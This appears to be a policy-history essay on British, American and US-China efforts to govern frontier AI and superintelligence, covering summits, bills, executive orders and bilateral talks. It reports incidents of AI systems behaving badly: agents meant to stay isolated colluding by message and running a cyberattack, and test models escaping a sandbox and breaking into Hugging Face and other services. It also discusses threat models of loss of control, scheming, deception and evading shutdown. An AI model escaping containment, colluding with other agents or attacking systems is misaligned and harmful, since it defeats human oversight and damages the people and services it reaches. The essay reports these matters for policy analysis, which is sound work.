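Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics wrote to Sunak to complain that he had planned a closed event about remote existential risks, and that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. They wrote that people were already losing work or facing unfair decisions because of AI, and that those people had no seat at the summit.

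Sunak's defenders could answer that a government can work on both kinds of harm. The declaration also covers fairness, bias and privacy, and the institute's plans included tests for harm to society. Officials had been studying bias for years, while hardly anyone in government had worked on loss of control. This was a good reply in 2023, but it weakened in 2025, when ministers removed bias from the institute's priorities.

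The charge that the summit served the companies is stronger. Governments recognised the heads of the laboratories as partners, the promises those heads made could not be enforced in court, and the summit produced no new law. Sunak later became an adviser to Anthropic. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted that the company had signed an agreement with the government in February 2025 and joined a research partnership that July. Both came after Sunak had lost office, so neither shows that he favoured Anthropic as prime minister, but the appointment gave his critics a reason to look again at the 2023 summit.

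The best argument for voluntary access is that the government could not test the models without the companies' consent, and could hardly have written a competent law without testing them first. That justified relying on voluntary access for a year or two, but it is a weaker reason to still rely on it in 2026.

### From safety to security

The later summits gave less and less attention to control, as their names suggest. The AI Safety Summit was followed by the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

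Britain and South Korea held the Seoul meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. This is the closest any of the summits came to a limit on building dangerous AI. The companies set the level themselves, as they later did under the EU's code of practice. Several governments also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

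The most lasting product of Bletchley was the "State of the Science" report that the governments there had asked for. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it, with its secretariat at the institute, and officials asked him to summarise existing research without recommending policy. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The report described loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It reported that experts agreed the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause this, but differed widely on how likely it was in the coming years. A second edition followed in February 2026. The reports did not settle that disagreement, but they gave officials from many countries a shared account of it.

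In Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused. A British government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious threats, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

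Work on loss of control continued under the new name. The change could have signalled an end to it, since "security" usually refers to human enemies. In July 2025 the government and several partners began to fund alignment research, and the institute went on testing for dangerous autonomy. Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind to become one of the institute's research directors, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it had sharpened discussion of AI risk inside the British government, in partner governments and among the public. He was leaving for family reasons and starting a non-profit for alignment research. He is sympathetic to the institute, but his account is consistent with how much ministers relied on its advice in 2026.

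The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, especially in poorer countries.

### The bill that did not come

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer words. A year later Ritchie and his co-authors noted that the government had yet to act, and by the start of December 2026 it had still not introduced a bill. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

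In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. One reason for the proposal was an incident in July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation reportedly found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them carried out a cyberattack. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which ministers rejected.

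In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. The Society for Computers & Law summarised the report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each had its own threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it. The committee wanted to keep the AI Security Institute as a source of technical evidence and create a separate regulator with legal powers.

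| Task | The institute in 2026 | The regulator that MPs want |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a model | Needs the company's cooperation | Would have a legal basis for access |
| Checking a company's claims about safety | Can do so only with the company's help | Could require independent verification |
| Dangerous training or testing | Cannot stop it | Could pause it |
| Release and use | Can only advise | Could delay or prohibit release, or suspend a service |

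The power to pause training matters most for superintelligence, because Bostrom's worry about hidden aims applies before a company releases anything. The committee wanted safeguards during development as well as after release.

### Parliament and superintelligence in 2026

Some members of Parliament want to ban superintelligence. A campaign group briefed more than 140 lawmakers on the risk that it could cause extinction, and by February 2026 over 100 parliamentarians had supported the group's statement (*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*). The group then began to argue for a ban, on the ground that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a bill to ban it, and American lawmakers have proposed similar legislation (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In September more than 70 MPs and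 peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Parliament rarely passes a bill that ministers oppose, so Sobel's has little chance as it stands. As Vinge objected, a British ban also could not stop laboratories elsewhere. But it could bind Google DeepMind's work in London, and it would give British diplomats a specific law to ask other countries to copy.

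Burnham has begun with diplomacy. On 30 November 2026 he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that the world was at a "tipping point". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement, and said it had come much closer in recent months. The institute had told him it believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute remains "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Burnham asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him.

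An academic described the same danger to MPs in 2016, amid jokes about *Terminator*, and ten years later a prime minister described it to MPs on the advice of a government body that had tested AI systems.

Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair, and asked other countries to agree on four "guardrails" (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). These would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves the public good. The first guardrail directly addresses loss of control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for a system much more capable than its overseers.

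Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at that year's summit on 27 and 28 November. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's 2026 summit in Miami. President Trump, whose signature would matter most, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

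## Washington since 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Congress did not create one. Over the next three years the federal rules in force became weaker, while American legislators called for increasingly strong measures, up to a ban on superintelligence proposed in September 2026.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

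Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the subcommittee's senior Republican. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. It would set safety standards and test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers. Independent auditors would check that companies complied.

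Superintelligence came up when Blumenthal quoted a sentence Altman had written years before, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal misunderstood it, suggesting that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, then told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

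The witnesses and senators also raised most of the objections to licensing that people still make. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the government to regulate risky uses of AI through existing agencies. Blumenthal warned that companies would outmaneuver an agency without money and scientists. Hawley thought regulators usually end up serving the industry they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue the companies instead. Licensing can also protect large companies from small rivals who cannot afford the paperwork. To address this, Altman proposed exempting anyone below the threshold, which would protect a start-up but not a company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

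On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for AI legislation. It proposed that an independent body license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as face recognition. People could sue the companies over harm, which was Hawley's idea, and the companies would not be covered by the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The framework did not mention superintelligence or include a compute threshold, and the senators never turned all of it into a bill.

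Altman soon changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026 he was again among the company heads who wanted more government oversight than President Trump did, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Biden's order and the law behind it

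President Biden did not wait for Congress to act and signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. A president can impose duties on companies by executive order only if a law gives him that power, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act lets a president make factories fill military orders before others. It also lets him demand information from companies about the industries that national defence depends on, and the AI order used this second power.

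The order told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company that was developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The company had to describe:

- its training plans and how it protected the work from theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things.

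The order defined these models as large general-purpose models that performed, "or could be easily modified" to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threatened national security or public safety. It gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". With the third example, an American president had written loss of control into a legal definition, whereas Sherman's clause of 2003 had only asked officials to consider a machine that exceeded human capacity.

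The order also set a temporary compute threshold, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation and most developers had nothing to report.

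The rule also only required companies to report. If a company's tests had shown a model deceiving its overseers, the company would have had to tell the Commerce Department, but the rule gave the department no power to stop the release. Critics in business and the Republican Party nevertheless called the order an abuse of a law meant for war production. The complaint has some force, since Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the law in 1950. But for these reports Biden used only the law's power to demand information from companies, which is less intrusive than directing their factories.

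In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. He could do so without Congress because Biden had issued the order on his own authority to avoid a slow fight there.

### From reports to tests

Congress continued to ask for studies. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer recommended at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. The group also asked committees to define AGI better and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. A 2025 bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

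Some legislators wanted more than studies. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties, concerned about weapons and cyberattacks, introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office. According to the bill's table of contents, the office would oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which went further and dealt directly with superintelligence.

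The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. A company that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests, unless Congress used the results to pass another law.

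The bill defined artificial superintelligence as a system that could work alone for long periods in pursuit of broad aims, could match or exceed people in most domains, and might be able to change itself in ways that got round human control. Because the definition in Legisletter's *S. 2938* includes "match", a machine only as good as people would qualify if it met the other two conditions. Bostrom and Good meant a far more capable machine.

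Under the bill, the Department of Energy would assess how likely such a system was to arise. If it seemed likely, officials would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization", according to the copy of the text on Congress.wiki. The bill also counted loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior" among the incidents it covered, according to the summary on CongressDocket. The mention of a government takeover of AI companies is remarkable in a measure sponsored by a conservative Republican, though it was only an option for officials to study.

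The Senate had not debated S. 2938, but another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, included a testing programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938 in a large Senate AI bill in 2026. Her bill's full title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, and its acronym is TRUMP AMERICA AI. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, also a Republican, drafted a law on frontier models. Its key terms include catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent organisations that would verify developers' safety work, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

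### How Sanders came to propose a ban

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, proposed a halt to new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The findings in his Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cite warnings from experts and industry leaders about "catastrophic consequences". In June he proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

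In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said the models had also got into four other services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes incidents that Anthropic and Meta reported. Sanders's staff cited all three companies and noted that the developers had promised to pause if their systems became unsafe.

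On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Also that day, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a far milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

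Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

### What would count as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the plan, used broader wording than the bill they introduced, which Stan (2026) describes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions are broader than Hawley and Blumenthal's definition in one respect, because a system has to meet only one of two tests.

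| | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Sanders and Casar's first summary | Bill of 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds people in "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks |
| Other conditions | Works alone for long periods, and might change itself to escape control | None | None |
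| Dangerous ability without general ability | Not enough | Enough, if the system can disempower humanity | Enough, if the system can destroy or disempower humanity |

The first summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to have those abilities, wording close to that of Biden's order. The sponsors may have taken the phrase from the order or from the 2025 bill, but they did not say so.

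A system could be better than any person at mathematics and programming but worse than a competent adult at most other work, such as running a meeting, judging a witness or teaching ten-year-olds. It would seem to be legal under the first test, because mathematics and programming are only two domains, but that depends on how officials count. If they list ten professions, the system beats people in one or two. If they use AI researchers' preferred benchmarks, most of which might involve mathematics or code, it beats people at most tasks and its developer has committed a crime.

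The officials would also have to choose which people to compare an AI system with. A chatbot that knows some law, chemistry and Portuguese beats the average adult, who has never studied most subjects, at written questions in most of them, so a ban based on that comparison might already cover products on sale. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the ban covers only something close to what Bostrom described. The sponsors' move from "match" to "exceed" and from "a broad range" to "most" suggests they wanted the narrower reading, but the word "human" could still mean either group.

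The second test does not depend on general ability. A system with superhuman programming skills might break into power grids and banks, and so might help to disempower humanity, even if it were incompetent at many other tasks. OpenAI's models broke into five internet services, but that falls far short of disempowering humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system was able to do so, and prosecutors would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

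A separate part of the bill is more likely to apply to the mathematician-programmer. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that, according to Casar, "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include helping people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and changing the system's own functions. A superb programmer with access to its own code would have the last of these. Casar described a ban on systems that show such characteristics, whereas the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, treats self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch. The difference matters because a strict ban on systems that can deceive people would cover any model able to bluff at poker.

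### Ban, pause, department and penalties

The ban covers both developing and deploying superintelligence, so a company could not build it even for its own research, which the European Union's AI Act arguably allows. The ban is permanent in that it has no expiry date and no exception for systems proven safe, but a later Congress could repeal it.

The pause would begin at once and cover advanced AI, which the bill defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union uses the same threshold to trigger notification and safety duties, not a pause. Outside researchers have estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put the threshold below the best model of three years earlier.

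| Measure | Trigger, in training operations | What a developer must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| S. 2938 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Take part in federal testing before release | No Senate debate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | 10^25 or more | Stop, then obtain federal approval | No vote |

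The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Few federal departments are fully staffed, so this condition could matter as much as the number. The Senate confirms department heads, so a minority that favored the pause could prolong it by delaying their confirmation. A president who opposed the pause would have reason to fill the posts quickly with people who agreed with him.

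After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get final approval before release. The plan adds a pause and a ban on the most capable systems to the licensing agency Altman had asked for in 2023. The department would also monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of scientists, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command.

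It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This is the weakest provision, because a system that meets the second test can by definition destroy or disempower humanity, and officials could hardly count on deleting it before it escaped. NASA's team had explained in 1980 why unplugging a machine might not work. Most of the protection would have to come from the pause and the rules on precursor characteristics, because they apply earlier.

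People who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A court could dissolve companies that did so, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for making one without authority.

### The administration and the race

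On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) suggested he was unaware that the word has a specific meaning. He had just renamed AI in general, so he may have meant only that he would encourage AI. His policy is clearer in Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June. It asks companies to share new models with the government before release and rules out mandatory licensing. The order binds federal agencies but not Congress, so legislators could still pass a licensing law, though they would have to get it past his veto.

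In September he also announced plans for an AI Force and an AI czar to lead federal policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That month ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills, because AI agents had been escaping from controlled environments.

The administration's main argument against the ban is about competition with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said at the UN, adding that the United States was far ahead. The strength of this argument depends on whether the winner would control the machine. If the winner would, a country that stopped alone would hand enormous power to its rivals, but otherwise the first country to build it would gain nothing and suffer along with everyone else.

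Someone who holds the second view still has to explain what an American ban would achieve if China continued. If American companies are ahead, a ban would cause a delay roughly as long as their lead. If Trump is right that the lead is large, a pause would harm America less than he suggests and gain more time. If the lead is a few months, a unilateral pause would gain little. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

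The bill tries to answer them by making it American policy to seek such agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls, so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere. Casar compared this approach with Cold War agreements in a television interview recorded in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The comparison supports negotiation better than it supports a ban that the United States adopts first, since the United States did not give up its missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi Jinping, China's president, who was visiting Washington that week.

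*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that training requires. Development could resume once people had found adequate safeguards, which could take decades, whereas the Sanders bill has no such condition. According to the proposal, governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

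### Whether anyone could enforce it

A ban on superintelligence has to prohibit something that does not exist and that nobody can measure precisely. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because American courts strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could reasonably ask whose performance counted as "human". The sponsors could fix much of this problem by letting the department publish a list of tests and passing scores, but the list would need constant revision as models improved.

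The threshold of 10^25 operations is precise, but researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a model below it in 2028 may surpass one that was far above it in 2026. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. A department with power to change the number could keep up for a while, but it would have to regulate more and more companies.

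A large training run would be hard to hide. It needs thousands of chips that very few companies can make, and a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Current and former employees would also know about it. Several people inside the companies publicly supported the bill, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. Their support suggests that a company could not count on its staff to keep an illegal project secret, although they are a few employees out of many thousands and their support does not establish how likely the danger is.

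Voluntary rules also have an enforcement problem. The companies disclosed the July incidents themselves, which is a reason to trust them, but only after their models had reached other people's computers. Casar argued that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously. He did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

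### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 did not advance the bill. Fortune magazine had judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the outgoing Congress sits until January, when every bill it has not passed lapses.

On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to the insurance publication Claims Journal. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. In 2023 Hawley had suggested lawsuits as an alternative to an agency, but he meant suits by people whom AI had already harmed.

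The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have needed to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can meet the test by diverting its own resources to fight a practice. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous product can be unfair even before it causes the harm they fear. The executives' statements help, because the companies would struggle to dismiss their own leaders' warnings as absurd. But an order would bind only the five defendants, and a judge has no staff to decide which models are too advanced.

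Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate floor speech on 2 December. He warned that it could escape human control and that it also threatened jobs, privacy, children and democracy. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he cited recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email as possible early signs of catastrophic breakdown. He also mentioned a multi-day failure of a classified communications system at the NSA, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. These failures would not support his argument if ordinary software faults caused them. His evidence on public opinion was stronger. Hindustan Times also quotes his figures that 81 per cent of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit or suspend new data centres, though neither figure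 measures support for a ban on superintelligence.

Common Dreams also reported that shortly before the speech, Dario Amodei had announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that people could lose control of them. Opponents of the bill can cite this as proof that companies will stop without a law, and Sanders can reply that one company stopped while its competitors were free to continue.

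He plans to introduce the bill again in January 2027. Casar and Sanders had said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers. Even with both majorities, Democrats would normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and 34 senators could uphold a veto by Trump.

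## The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue of 2026

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Neither government's list of results includes the ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders had wanted them to discuss, or any other limit on what companies may build.

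Both governments had already accepted in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 that people might lose control of AI, though they had reached that position in different ways.

### What Chinese officials had said about control

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan's best-known aim was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Another aim was for China to be able to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025. The plan also called for research on "robot alienation", which it listed among the problems shared by all countries. The phrase suggests machines that turn away from their makers, but the plan did not explain it.

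Later official texts were more explicit.

- In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for AI. It asked for continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced AI.
- In September 2021 the same committee issued ethical norms. People must be able to stop an AI system at any time, it wrote, and AI must always be under human control.
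- In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated the demand for permanent human control.
- In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework. One of its risks was that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people.

"Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Officials often use it for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI concern political control, and require content to reflect "core socialist values". The right to stop a system and the 2024 list concern a machine that escapes its operators, so they are better evidence that some officials had the older warning in mind.

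### Geneva, Lima and a new Manhattan Project

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

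The two governments made more progress on a narrower question. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included the point in its published account of the meeting. The promise is specific, though it depends on trust because neither government can inspect the software in the other's command system.

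Three days later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, the law on which Biden had based his reporting rule.

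The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is much closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. The commission did not make its recommendation conditional on being able to control such systems. It offered little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build them, and China's published plans concentrated on using AI in industry and public services.

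Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, publicly defended the race proposal. He now helps run American policy towards China's AI industry as an under secretary of state and leader of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Trump has come closest to the proposal with the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 order that he compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to use AI to speed up scientific research, but does not make AGI a goal.

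### Two accounts of one agreement

US–China relations over AI were poor in 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of the most advanced American models, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless raised AI with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York just before Xi's visit. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The risks they discussed included out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue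 on AI, although the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted most of it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
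|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on the term "super intelligence" | Yes, between the two leaders | None listed |

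The two governments therefore promised the same things under different names. Their officials will exchange views, which commits neither side to a rule, and will have some way to communicate about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not explained what would count as an incident. The Chinese original, which appears in Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), does not settle the question, because its word for incident, *shijian*, can cover a deliberate attack as well as an accident.

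The Foreign Ministry also announced that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel and did not say whether they would be connected.

### Why Trump changed the name

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reported. A week later he ordered federal agencies to use the name "Super Intelligence". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, praises "the limitless opportunities" of these technologies and contains no warning about them. Trump meant the name as a compliment, whereas Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for a machine that might end human history.

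Trump also had a political reason for the new name. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls for restraints on it. Hindustan Times cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community.

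The name could still cause trouble. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI that reflected the abilities of the newest systems. If Congress adopted a narrower definition than the present one, "SI incident" would cover fewer events in Washington than "AI incident" would in Beijing, even though both governments would be using the same channel.

After the summit Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson politely declined to adopt the term, telling reporters that China respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

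The ministry did not explain why it kept "AI". One possible reason is that the literal Chinese translation of "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, is also the usual Chinese term for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A Chinese official who announced talks on *chaoji zhineng* would have seemed to mean machines beyond human ability. Some of America's partners also still call the technology artificial intelligence, according to a footnote in a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States and nine other countries signed in November (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

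### "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

On the morning of 24 September, before his talks with Xi, Trump posted that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Justice Department, which prosecutes people and companies that break the law.

Prosecution is a reasonable way to deal with people who use AI to commit crimes, and the fear of it may make executives more careful. But it is a poor way to prevent loss of control, because prosecutors normally act after the harm, cannot charge a machine, and have little power over a company in China.

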